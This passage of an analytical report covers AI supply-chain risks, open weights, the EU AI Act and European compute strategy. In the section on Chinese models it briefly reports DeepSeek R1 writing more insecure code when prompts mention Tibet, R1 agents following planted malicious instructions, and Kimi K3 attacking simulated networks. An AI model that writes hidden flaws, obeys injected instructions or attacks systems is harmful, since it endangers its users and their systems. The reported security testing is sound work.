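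Fable also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. A company that had tested its product on the original Fable therefore had to retest it.

The government's legal authority for the order is uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls. A bill then before Congress would have given the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. But a lab can't rely on winning that argument in time, because Anthropic complied within hours. The risk extends to other providers, as DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI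 to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Providers also retire hosted models for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It makes an exception for safety or legal problems. Retiring a base model also shuts down every customer's fine-tuned version of it.

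This will soon affect companies that have fine-tuned GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice, rather than six, that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027. Customers will lose their specialised models that day, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new fine-tuning jobs. Some may be able to keep a model running by paying for dedicated capacity, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee this option.

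A lab that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws the model or goes out of business. The lab can store a spare copy, and nobody can change its model without its knowledge. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends open weights as one protection against losing access to hosted models. It notes that when a government order cuts off a hosted model, customers usually have no contractual remedy because the supplier is obeying the law.

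Model weights are cheap to store but can be expensive to run. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s, which cost about $610,000 a year at $2 an hour each. Many labs avoid that cost by renting access to open-weight models from a cloud company. The company can stop offering the model, but a lab that has kept the weights and its own adapter can move to another host.

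Labs that prefer hosted models can prepare by making their products work with several of them. They also need their own test questions and a record of acceptable answers, so that they can quickly tell whether a replacement is good enough. They should store these themselves, because suppliers close testing tools as well as models. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its hosted evaluation service to shut down on 30 November 2026. A second supplier gives little protection if the same government can restrict both, and another model may not do the job as well.

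### Will developers keep publishing weights?

A lab that has stored a base model's weights can keep running its current product. To improve that product, it will eventually need a newer base model, which developers have no obligation to publish. Several have withheld their best models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while publishing smaller models, and Meta has kept Muse Wonder closed.

Licences can also change between versions. European companies could build on Meta's Llama 3.1, but the terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, did not allow companies based in the EU to do so. Their customers could still use products built with it elsewhere. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. This requirement is easy to meet, but it is a drawback for companies that would rather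 not advertise where their model came from.

A new licence normally applies only to new models. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable as long as the user follows its terms, so a lab can keep building on a model it obtained under that licence. Custom licences need closer reading, particularly the terms on when the developer can end them.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which adds a political risk. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that China could control the release of model weights with a few additions to rules it published in 2023. Woodward and Rogoyski also think China might restrict future models, for example if someone used an earlier one to attack Chinese interests. Neither source reports that China has decided to do this.

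American policy could also reduce the supply of base models. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule covers chips and servers, not models, but Chinese labs that rent computing power abroad may find it harder to train their next models. Labs elsewhere that build specialised models would then have weaker base models to choose from.

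### Security and procurement concerns about Chinese models

Some concerns about Chinese models apply only to hosted services. A company may expose its customers' data if it sends requests to a server in China, but it sends nothing to the developer if it runs the weights on its own computers. However, downloading a model doesn't remove any unwanted behaviour it learned in training.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time in baseline tests. When the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to about 27%. CrowdStrike thought this could be an accidental effect of political training, and did not show that DeepSeek had planted a backdoor. But a lab building on R1 could easily miss such a pattern, because few developers would think to mention Tibet in a coding test.

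The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a more general weakness that September. Agents built on one version of R1 were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The model is old, and a specialist can train a base model further to resist such attacks, but the results are still a good reason to test a base model for security before building an agent on it.

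A different concern is that Kimi K3 itself can carry out attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 in which Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards to measure what they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a company that builds on it has to add its own.

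A government can't erase copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, but it can stop its own departments from buying products that contain the model. Australia, for instance, banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. A specialist that sells to governments or defence companies could lose customers this way even if its model still worked. An opinion article published by CEPA, a think tank, therefore overstates the case when it argues that open models attract customers because "no country can suddenly announce a ban on its use".

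A lab can protect itself by keeping a second base model ready, preferably from a developer in another country, because a rule from Beijing or a procurement ban in Washington could affect two Chinese models at once. Alternatives to Chinese models include Mistral's models, Ai2's Olmo and Meta's open-weight releases, though a lab may have to accept lower quality. The cost depends on how much training the lab does. Repeating the training Ai2 used to specialise a coding agent in one codebase would cost about $1,300, whereas repeating Composer 2's training on a second base could cost $28 million or more.

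### How suppliers' charges divide the profit

Specialists that fine-tune hosted models typically pay their supplier twice, once to train the model and again each time a customer uses it. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study this arrangement with a mathematical model in which one supplier serves two competing specialists. The specialists prepare their own data and upload it, and the supplier trains and runs the resulting models. Leaving out other costs, the arrangement gives two simple sums:

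specialist's profit = (price − inference fee) × uses − (fine-tuning fee + data cost) × examples

supplier's profit = (inference fee − serving cost) × uses + (fine-tuning fee − training cost) × examples

The fine-tuning and inference fees cancel out when the two companies' profits are added together, so their direct effect is to move money from one company to the other. Indirectly, a higher fine-tuning fee discourages the specialist from using more data, which may make the product worse, and a higher inference fee may force it to raise its price and lose customers.

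Suppose a specialist lab sells a legal assistant that answers 10 million questions a year at $1 each. The supplier of its base model charges the lab 40 cents a question and spends 20 cents on computing. The lab has also prepared 30,000 training examples at $50 each, about as many as Thomson Reuters used for its legal assistant CoCounsel. After these expenses, the lab makes $4.5 million in the first year and the supplier makes $2 million. If the supplier raises its fee to 60 cents and nothing else changes, the lab's profit falls by 44% to $2.5 million and the supplier's doubles to $4 million.

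The example ignores the fine-tuning fee because it would be tiny by comparison. At the prices in the earlier table, training on 100 million tokens costs $3,200 even with Tinker's Kimi-K3.1-Pro. For a product with many users, the inference fee therefore largely determines how the two companies share the profit.

Qian and colleagues found that as computing costs fall, the base model supplier's profit rises and customers benefit, but the specialists' profits may fall. One likely reason is that cheaper fine-tuning lets competing specialists all improve their products to keep up with one another, so none gains an advantage it can charge for.

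The result depends partly on specialists having only one supplier, which is rarely the case. Competition has pushed some prices down. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than the previous version. Open-weight models strengthen a specialist's position further, because several cloud companies can run the same model and none can charge much more than the others. However, cheaper general models may also compete with the specialist's own product at a lower price.

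### When the supplier enters the market

Anthropic, whose models Cursor sold to programmers, began competing with Cursor when it launched its own coding tool, Claude Code. Sacra's *Anthropic's Claude Code vs Cursor* dates the launch to February 2025. The tool gave Anthropic direct contact with programmers and let it learn from how they used its models, which had previously been one of Cursor's advantages.

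The Claude Code subsidy that Cursor struggled to match also seems to have grown quickly. According to The Decoder, a $200 subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing a month in 2025 and about $5,000 a month the following year. These estimates come from Cursor's side and describe heavy use, so the average subscriber probably cost Anthropic much less.

Cursor protected itself by training Composer on an open-weight base, which let it control the product's running costs. Few specialists could afford to do the same, and doing so wouldn't stop a richer competitor from selling at a loss. Cursor's plans for business customers remained profitable, which suggests that contracts with companies also gave it some protection. A specialist in a small field may be safer because large suppliers have little to gain from entering its market.

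### When a modifier becomes a provider under the EU AI Act

A firm that sells a modified model in the European Union can also take on legal duties under the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems with high-risk uses, and a firm can fall under either or both.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the AI Act means.

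The table applies the threshold to some of the earlier examples, as if an outside firm had done the work. The Olmo figures use chip-hours to approximate FLOPs.

| Modification | Computing, as a share of the original's | Above one-third? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the larger Olmo 3 base into a chat model | 0.6% | No |
| Training Kimi K2.5 on another trillion tokens | 3% | No |
| Turning the larger Olmo 3 base into a reasoning model | 9% | No |
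| Composer 2 | about 300% | Yes |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | Yes |

Most specialists would stay well below the threshold. To reach it, a firm would have to train Kimi K2.5 on about 10 trillion more tokens, and few fields have even one trillion. If a firm can't find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and a third of 10²³ FLOPs for other general-purpose models.

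At $2 an hour and 35% utilisation, those thresholds correspond to about $5.3 million and $53,000 of computing. The $308,000 run on a trillion tokens would be nearly six times the lower threshold. A lab may therefore avoid some duties by choosing a base model with published training figures over one whose developer doesn't disclose them.

A firm that does become a provider has to document its changes, publish a summary of the training data it added and have a policy for complying with copyright law. These duties cover only the modification. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs, and Composer 2 took roughly 2.3 × 10²⁵ by the earlier estimates, including its base model. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose, Cursor would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

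### When a fine-tuned product becomes high-risk

Whether a product is high-risk depends on what the provider intends it to do, not on the amount of training. One group of high-risk systems covers safety components in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some machinery and medical devices. The other covers a list of sensitive uses, including choosing job applicants, marking students' work, assessing people's creditworthiness and managing critical infrastructure.

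The same model can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another. A legal research tool for a judge is on the high-risk list, but a similar tool for a private law firm generally isn't. An $8 fine-tune that ranks job applicants could carry more duties than a $300,000 model that drafts contracts. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless they profile people.

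The company that sells a high-risk system under its own name is normally its provider, even if it only wrote instructions for someone else's model. A company can also become the provider by changing the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, arrange human oversight and assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the list, it can do the assessment itself.

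ePotentia's *The gaps in Europe’s Frontier AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from a Belgian AI company, argues that this puts small firms in a difficult position. They become responsible for a system whose base model they did not train and whose training data they can't fully examine. Open-source developers add to the difficulty, because the Act exempts them from giving technical documentation to the firms that use their models, unless the models have systemic risk.

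The timetable for these duties has been in dispute. The Act originally set most of them to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The duties on general-purpose models started in August 2025.

A specialist can make compliance easier by choosing a well-documented base such as Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and by keeping its own test results as evidence that the product works. ePotentia warns that a base chosen for easier compliance may be less capable than the best open models, most of which come from outside Europe. A less capable base would make the firm's product harder to sell.

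## Europe and other regions without a frontier lab

Europe has no frontier lab of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. European governments therefore face much the same choice as a smaller lab. They can specialise instead of competing at the frontier, try to spend enough to reach it, or rely on other countries' models while keeping a fallback.

### How much computing power Europe has

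Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so Europe would have about 860,000. OpenAI alone was using about twice that at the end of 2025.

Trade data also suggest that Europe has a small share of AI computing power. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show roughly where they go next. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe shares the remaining 18% with Japan, the Gulf states, India and everyone else. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

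*Pooling Europe's compute*, a study by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives much lower estimates, of 123,000 H100 equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026 and 1.4 million in the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply around 12 million for the United States, so the RAND study must cover a much narrower set of data centres. But the ratio of American to European compute is fairly similar, at about 11 to one in the RAND study and 14 to one in Epoch AI's figures. Counting confirmed and likely projects, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect the American lead to narrow to about six to one by 2030.

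Europe controls less AI computing power than its share of the world total suggests. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of their data centres are in Europe. A cluster in Ireland or Finland can therefore count towards Europe's share even though a company in Seattle decides who uses it.

### AI factories and gigafactories

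The EU already pays for a network of "AI factories", supercomputing centres with AI chips and staff who help companies and researchers use them. EuroHPC JU, which buys supercomputers for the EU and participating countries, puts the investment at €2.6 billion for 19 factories in 16 countries, along with 13 smaller partner sites called antennas.

In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven much larger sites, which it calls gigafactories. Four would each have at least 75,000 advanced chips and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026).

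The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) explains that the sites would reach that size in two phases. A medium site would start with as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and grow to at least three times as many. A large site would start with up to twice as many chips as that factory and grow to at least four times as many. These ratios imply that the factory has about 25,000 chips. The seven sites would therefore have up to about 250,000 chips in total in the first phase and at least 600,000 in the second.

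If those chips were as fast as the GB300s that Mistral is installing near Paris, 600,000 of them would match about 1.5 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028. If OpenAI's computing power only doubled each year, the company would have almost 10 million H100 equivalents by then.

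Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of offers alone means little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. A second delay, in November, is more worrying. The organisers kept the December date for the three large sites but gave bidders for the four medium ones until 4 February 2027, because some governments needed more time to approve their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

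Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton have formed a group to bid for one AI gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

### Money announced and money spent

The headline budget for the gigafactories is €30 billion, of which €10 billion would be public, but Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, put the amount committed at only about €1 billion.

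Private companies pay to build each site, and the EU and national governments promise to buy some of its computing time once it opens. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing infrastructure, and national governments must at least match them. A large site can receive up to €1 billion from the EU over both phases, but it would need almost €6 billion of computing infrastructure to qualify for the full amount. Spending the EU's maximum of €5 billion across all seven sites would require about €29 billion of infrastructure, close to the headline figure.

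The table compares these sums with Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $770 million a week. It uses an exchange rate of about $1.17 to the euro.

| Programme | Amount | Status in early December 2026 | Time Anthropic would take to spend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories | €2.6 billion | Under way | 4 weeks |
| Gigafactories, first phase, EU | €1 billion | Committed but not spent | 11 days |
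| Gigafactories, first phase, national | At least €1 billion | Required, with some budgets unfinished | 11 days |
| Gigafactories, second phase, EU | €4 billion | Depends on the EU budget after 2027 | 6 weeks |
| Gigafactories, second phase, national | At least €4 billion | Depends on the EU's share | 6 weeks |
| Gigafactories, private investors | €20 billion | Expected | 30 weeks |
| Scaleup Europe Fund | About €5 billion | Target | 8 weeks |

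The comparison is a little unfair to Europe, because Anthropic's bill is mostly for a single quarter's use, while a gigafactory's chips would work for several years. But even if every investor paid in full, the programme would cost less than Anthropic now spends in a year. Full funding would also provide only €50,000 per chip, which has to cover the chip and its share of the building, network and power supply.

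The European Commission announced the Scaleup Europe Fund in 2025 to help growing technology companies raise large sums without moving to the United States. The fund will invest in AI and several other fields, and its total target is less than twice what Mistral raised in September 2026.

Europe is furthest behind in private investment. American private AI investment reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk (2026). The most comparable European figure is older and counts only start-ups. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) reports that investors put more than $35 billion into AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024, and that the EU attracted only 6% of it, about $2.1 billion. Mistral's latest round alone was larger than that, so Europe's position has improved, but mainly because of one company.

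### The case for specialising

Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, argues that the EU should not "try to play the US at its own game". Most of the economic benefit of AI will come from ordinary companies learning to use it, which takes years and rarely requires the newest model. A manufacturer that wants to predict when its machines will fail can use a small model trained on its own records. On this view, Europe should help thousands of companies do that and let American investors pay for frontier models.

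A lab also needs a way to sell its model. Microsoft can put AI into its office software, Google into search and Meta into advertising, so each has a large business that can pay for training. Europe has few such companies, and it lacks large cloud providers and investors willing to fund start-ups through years of losses. Bruegel thinks governments might replace some of the missing investment, but they can't create the customers. If governments pay for chips while labs still lack customers, European labs will still have to sell through American companies.

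Aleph Alpha's retreat from general models fits this argument well. Mistral fits it less well because it still trains general models, although it has grown by serving large companies.

Bruegel's cost figures are much weaker. It put the cost of equipping nine European supercomputing centres to match Meta's largest at $162 billion a year, assuming each centre buys 600,000 chips at $30,000 each and replaces all of them every year. The chips would lose only about $45 billion of value in the first year at the depreciation rate assumed by Cottier and colleagues, in a study Bruegel also cites. Europe also wouldn't need nine such centres to train one model. Bruegel expected a frontier model to cost $60 billion to train by 2030, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, or about $160 million of computing in the earlier example.

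Bruegel also estimated how large an economy must be to pay for frontier AI. It assumed that AI raises productivity by 3% in the 90% of the economy outside digital firms, and that digital firms collect half of the gain:

yearly return to digital firms = GDP × 90% × 3% × 50% = 1.35% of GDP

An industry that invests €1 trillion a year would then need customers with a combined GDP of more than €70 trillion, about as much as the EU, the United States and the other advanced economies together. Bruegel concludes that Europe and America should remain one market.

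But €1 trillion is the budget of an entire industry, and Europe would only need to support one lab. For the EU's economy of about €18 trillion, the same formula gives a yearly return of €243 billion. Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate is about €34 billion a year, so a European lab could cover a bill of that size by capturing a seventh of the return. Mistral's revenue forecast for the end of 2026 is about €0.8 billion a year, or 0.3% of the return. By Bruegel's reasoning, the European market is large enough to support a lab with Anthropic's compute bill. The harder problem is winning customers from American labs, as Bruegel's argument about missing outlets suggests.

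The strategy relies on good general models remaining available to European companies. Bruegel acknowledged the risk of depending on American models but argued that many models are at least partly open, so companies can run them without permission, and that splitting the market would hurt both sides. The American order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 weakened the second argument, because it showed that the US government might cut off allies for security reasons whatever the economic cost. The order did less to weaken the first argument, because it would not have affected a factory running a fine-tuned model on its own computers.

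It is also unclear how much money specialists would make. Bruegel describes the market for adapted models as very competitive, with more than a dozen new ones appearing every hour in 2024, and concludes that it needs no subsidy. Easy entry is good for customers but makes it hard for any one specialist to charge much.

### Who profits if the value lies in applications?

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) takes the case for applications further than Bruegel does, arguing that general models have become a cheap commodity and that companies building products on them will displace the labs that train them. If so, Europe has lost little by not having a frontier lab.

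Events since Grogan wrote in March have not supported this. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled in the first eight months of the year. The model makers have also moved into applications, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. In the legal assistant example, the base model's supplier took 40 cents of every dollar customers paid, and could raise its share if the specialist had no alternative.

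Most of the benefit could still stay in Europe, because companies that use AI gain as well as those that sell it. On Bruegel's assumptions, AI would add €486 billion a year to the EU's economy, with half going to digital firms. If American companies took all of that half, Europe would keep the other €243 billion through cheaper goods, higher profits and higher wages. If they took only 40% of it, as in the legal example, Europe would keep about €390 billion. The 3% productivity gain behind these figures and the equal split are guesses, but they show why a government might sensibly care more about how widely companies use AI than about who trained it.

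Companies with exclusive data may gain more from specialised models than application start-ups do. If dozens of start-ups can adapt the same open model, competition will pass most of the gain on to their customers. An aircraft maker with decades of maintenance records is in a stronger position because nobody else can train on those records. It may hire a specialist to build the model and keep most of the value itself.

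Gains spread over thousands of companies are also hard to pool into funding for a frontier lab. Anthropic can put its revenue into its next model, while a German machine maker that saves money with AI will probably spend the savings on machines or dividends. A region could therefore profit from specialising and remain just as dependent on others for its base models.

Europe also pays foreign suppliers for the hardware, so a good part of the cost of running a European model in a European data centre would still go to companies in California. The gigafactories can buy chips from any "like-minded" country, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

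### The case for a European frontier model

People who want a European frontier model think Europe can't count on buying something so important from others. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended €100 billion for AI infrastructure in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. He also proposed an AI research centre similar to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that 24 countries fund together.

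France, Germany and the European Commission announced the Frontier AI Initiative in late 2025, with a launch due in early 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that supports the idea, describes it in *Frontier AI initiative* as a public-private non-profit that its backers want to make the best-funded of its kind in the world.

CFG does not think Europe should simply copy OpenAI. Commercial labs are under pressure to release models quickly, so they have less reason to try unusual methods that might take years to work. A non-profit could concentrate on models that people can understand and reliably control. Hospitals, public services and the armed forces need that reliability more than slightly higher benchmark scores. Once a method worked, the non-profit could pass it to European companies that private investors would then fund.

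CFG also argues that Europe must act quickly, because the cost of developing frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year and from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train them. Anthropic's recent figures make the deadline look less strict and the project more feasible. A group of European governments could afford the research compute for one 10²⁶ FLOP model a year, which would cost at most about $1.7 billion by the earlier estimates. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips as fast as GB300s could finish the final training run in about two weeks at 35% utilisation.

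Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think Europe could connect its existing data centres through distributed training, so it might not have to wait for a gigafactory. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their adjustments to the model after every step, so they need extremely fast connections and usually sit in one place. In one common form of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

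Sites that train a model together spend less time waiting if they exchange adjustments less often. As a rough example, the adjustments for a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sending them over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds. If each training step takes 10 seconds, sites that exchange after every step would spend most of their time waiting. Exchanging after every 100 steps would add less than 2% to the total time. But the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn a little less from the same data.

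By the narrower RAND count, all of Europe's AI computing power could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 27 days. Most of it is already in use, however, and a tenth of it would take nine months. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele note that distributed training adds no chips. Its main advantages are that several medium-sized sites can get electricity faster than one very large site, and that governments may find it easier to agree if more of them host a site.

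They also name a lack of capital as the chief reason Europe is behind, and no training method can fix that. Enough computing power for one training run would not create a frontier lab either. Stasenko and Langlais's argument about continuous practice applies here, since a new institution would have to learn what its rivals have spent years finding out. CERN shows that European countries can share an expensive laboratory for decades, but unlike CERN, a shared AI lab would have rivals trying to build a better model every six months and companies offering its researchers millions of dollars to leave.

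CFG replies that the initiative can avoid the usual faults of European projects if it has a strong leader, pays competitive salaries and doesn't need every government to approve each decision. That may be possible, but governments that contribute money usually want a say in how it is spent and where the jobs go. CFG also wants researchers from many countries to work together while protecting the results from espionage. Each new partner would bring money and talent but would also add a place from which secrets could leak.

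A technically successful European model would still need users. CFG's plan to hand successful work to private companies does little to address Bruegel's objection about missing customers. European governments could help by promising to use the model in their own services, much as they have promised to buy computing time at the gigafactories. However, they would have to accept a worse model if it fell behind.

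### The case for secure access and an open fallback

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that more than a handful of countries can train models at the leaders' pace. They think other countries should concentrate on what they can control, such as where models run, what data the models use and who is allowed to use them. They recommend negotiating guaranteed access to frontier models, running models on domestic computers and keeping open-weight models in reserve. They also want countries to share resources with their neighbours, train more specialists and fix basic weaknesses in computer security.

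This approach is attractive because no single part has to work perfectly. If the US government restricts a model, hospitals and ministries can switch to an open one. If China stops releasing weights, they can keep running the versions they have. Most of the time they would use the best models available, so they would give up less capability than if they insisted on European models.

A fallback model below the frontier is also fairly cheap. By the earlier estimates, pretraining a model such as GLM-5 costs about $11 million. Even if experiments cost many times that, the total would be a small part of the gigafactory budget. Mistral already trains such models, and a government could pay it or a public laboratory to keep training them.

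The approach assumes that a model some months behind is good enough in an emergency. For drafting letters or summarising medical records, it almost certainly is. Computer security is a harder case, because attackers may have a better model. In the British and American assessment from July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. But it didn't take complete control of the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. A defender who relied on Kimi K3 to find weaknesses could miss the most dangerous ones.

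A government can break a promise of guaranteed access in a crisis. Supporters can reply that Europe has bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. These machines are so important that Europe 2031 checks its forecast of the world's AI computing power against the number that will exist. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, argue that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in AI infrastructure, and a partner in that effort would have a better claim to access than a customer would. However, ASML's machines contain important American parts, and a ban on exporting them would hurt European companies too, so the threat of a ban is probably more useful for getting a good agreement than for enforcing one.

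Domestic computing power may be less independent than it sounds. A gigafactory must find customers for the capacity governments don't buy, and the tender allows large American cloud companies to be among its biggest customers. Open Future points out that the services these companies sell from the site may not have to meet the sovereignty conditions. If public buyers' share of the computing time matched their maximum share of the cost, they would get about a third, and the rest could go to the American companies Europe is trying to depend on less.

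That may be a reasonable compromise at first, because an empty data centre benefits no one. The tender requires bidders that depend on a few large customers to plan how they will attract more European customers within a set time. If governments want the capacity for emergencies, they should also secure the right to take over more of it when access to foreign models fails, because a site full of American customers could otherwise be hard for Europe to use.

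### What other governments choose to build

Countries outside Europe face the same problem, usually with less money. Apart from a few large spenders such as the United Arab Emirates and Japan, national programmes have rarely disclosed more than a few hundred million dollars in funding, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI* by CNAS, an American think tank. CNAS also found that more than three-fifths of the projects it tracks have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner have an American one.

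Governments disagree about whether to build on someone else's model. consensusdrift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* examined 40 national model projects in the CNAS data that disclose how they built their models. Seventeen trained from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model and four did both. Meta's Llama was the most common base, with 14 of 36 recorded uses, compared with five for Alibaba's Qwen. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so many of these projects either chose their base before that was true or preferred an American one for political reasons.

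Far fewer governments would train models from scratch if saving money were their only concern. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power among the motives for doing so. A country may want to show that it can build a model, train its own experts or have a model that works well in its languages, and fine-tuning Llama achieves only some of these aims.

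South Korea, India and Switzerland each funded models trained from scratch, under very different arrangements. The table covers one model from each country. Its pretraining cost estimates use the same assumptions as before, 35% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, and exclude experiments and later training.

| | South Korea | India | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LG's K-EXAONE | Sarvam 105B | Apertus 70B |
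| Public support | About ₩530 billion ($380 million) planned for several teams | About ₹99 crore ($11 million) in chip subsidies for Sarvam | About CHF 20 million and more than 10 million chip-hours for a wider research programme |
| Chips | About 500 for a team at the start | 4,096 H100s for six months | Up to 4,096 GH200s |
| Parameters | 236 billion, 23 billion active | 105 billion, about 10 billion active | 70 billion, all active |
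| Training tokens | 11 trillion | About 12 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Pretraining FLOPs | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Estimated pretraining cost | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $10 million |

### South Korea's competition

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, led by LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage and NC AI, to compete in its programme, and planned to drop the weakest as the contest went on. It helped them with chips, data and staff, and asked for models that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones.

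All five produced a large model within about five months. K-EXAONE scored slightly higher in LG's own tests than Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of almost the same size, though Qwen 3 was several months old by then. That is a good result for a final training run costing a few million dollars, but the winners can expect to match strong open-weight models more easily than closed frontier ones. LG and SK Telecom can also reach users by putting the models into their own products and services, which gives them the kind of commercial outlet Bruegel thinks Europe lacks.

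The ministry was strict about independence. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of South Korea's best-known AI developers, partly because Naver's model used an image-processing component that Alibaba had trained. Naver thought it was reasonable to use a standard component. This kind of rule protects a country from licence changes and hidden flaws, but it also makes teams pay to rebuild components they could download for free. A company building a commercial product would probably have kept Alibaba's component.

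### India and Sarvam AI

India hosts 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, according to CNAS (2026). Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, is among the best known, and its history offers limited evidence on whether scarcity makes labs specialise. In May 2025 it released Sarvam-M, a version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model that it had trained further on Indian languages, mathematics and code. After the government gave it access to 4,096 H100s, Sarvam trained its own general models from scratch and presented them at a summit in Delhi in February 2026.

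Six months on those chips is about 18 million chip-hours, worth $36 million at $2 an hour. The estimated final training run for the 105-billion-parameter model would use only about 3% of that. Some of the rest presumably went to a smaller model, experiments, reinforcement learning and idle time. India's subsidy therefore paid mainly for the chance to learn how to train a model, which is probably what a new lab needs most.

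Sarvam trained a general model, but its advantage comes from a specialised market. Its models cover 22 Indian languages, and the company has concentrated on speech because many Indians would rather talk to a service than type. It has also worked with Aadhaar, the national identity system, on voice services that run on the government's own computers. A foreign lab could easily improve its Hindi, but it has less reason to work on smaller languages or install a model inside an Indian government office.

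### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, training data and code. They excluded material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the owners opted out after the material was collected. The training data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German.

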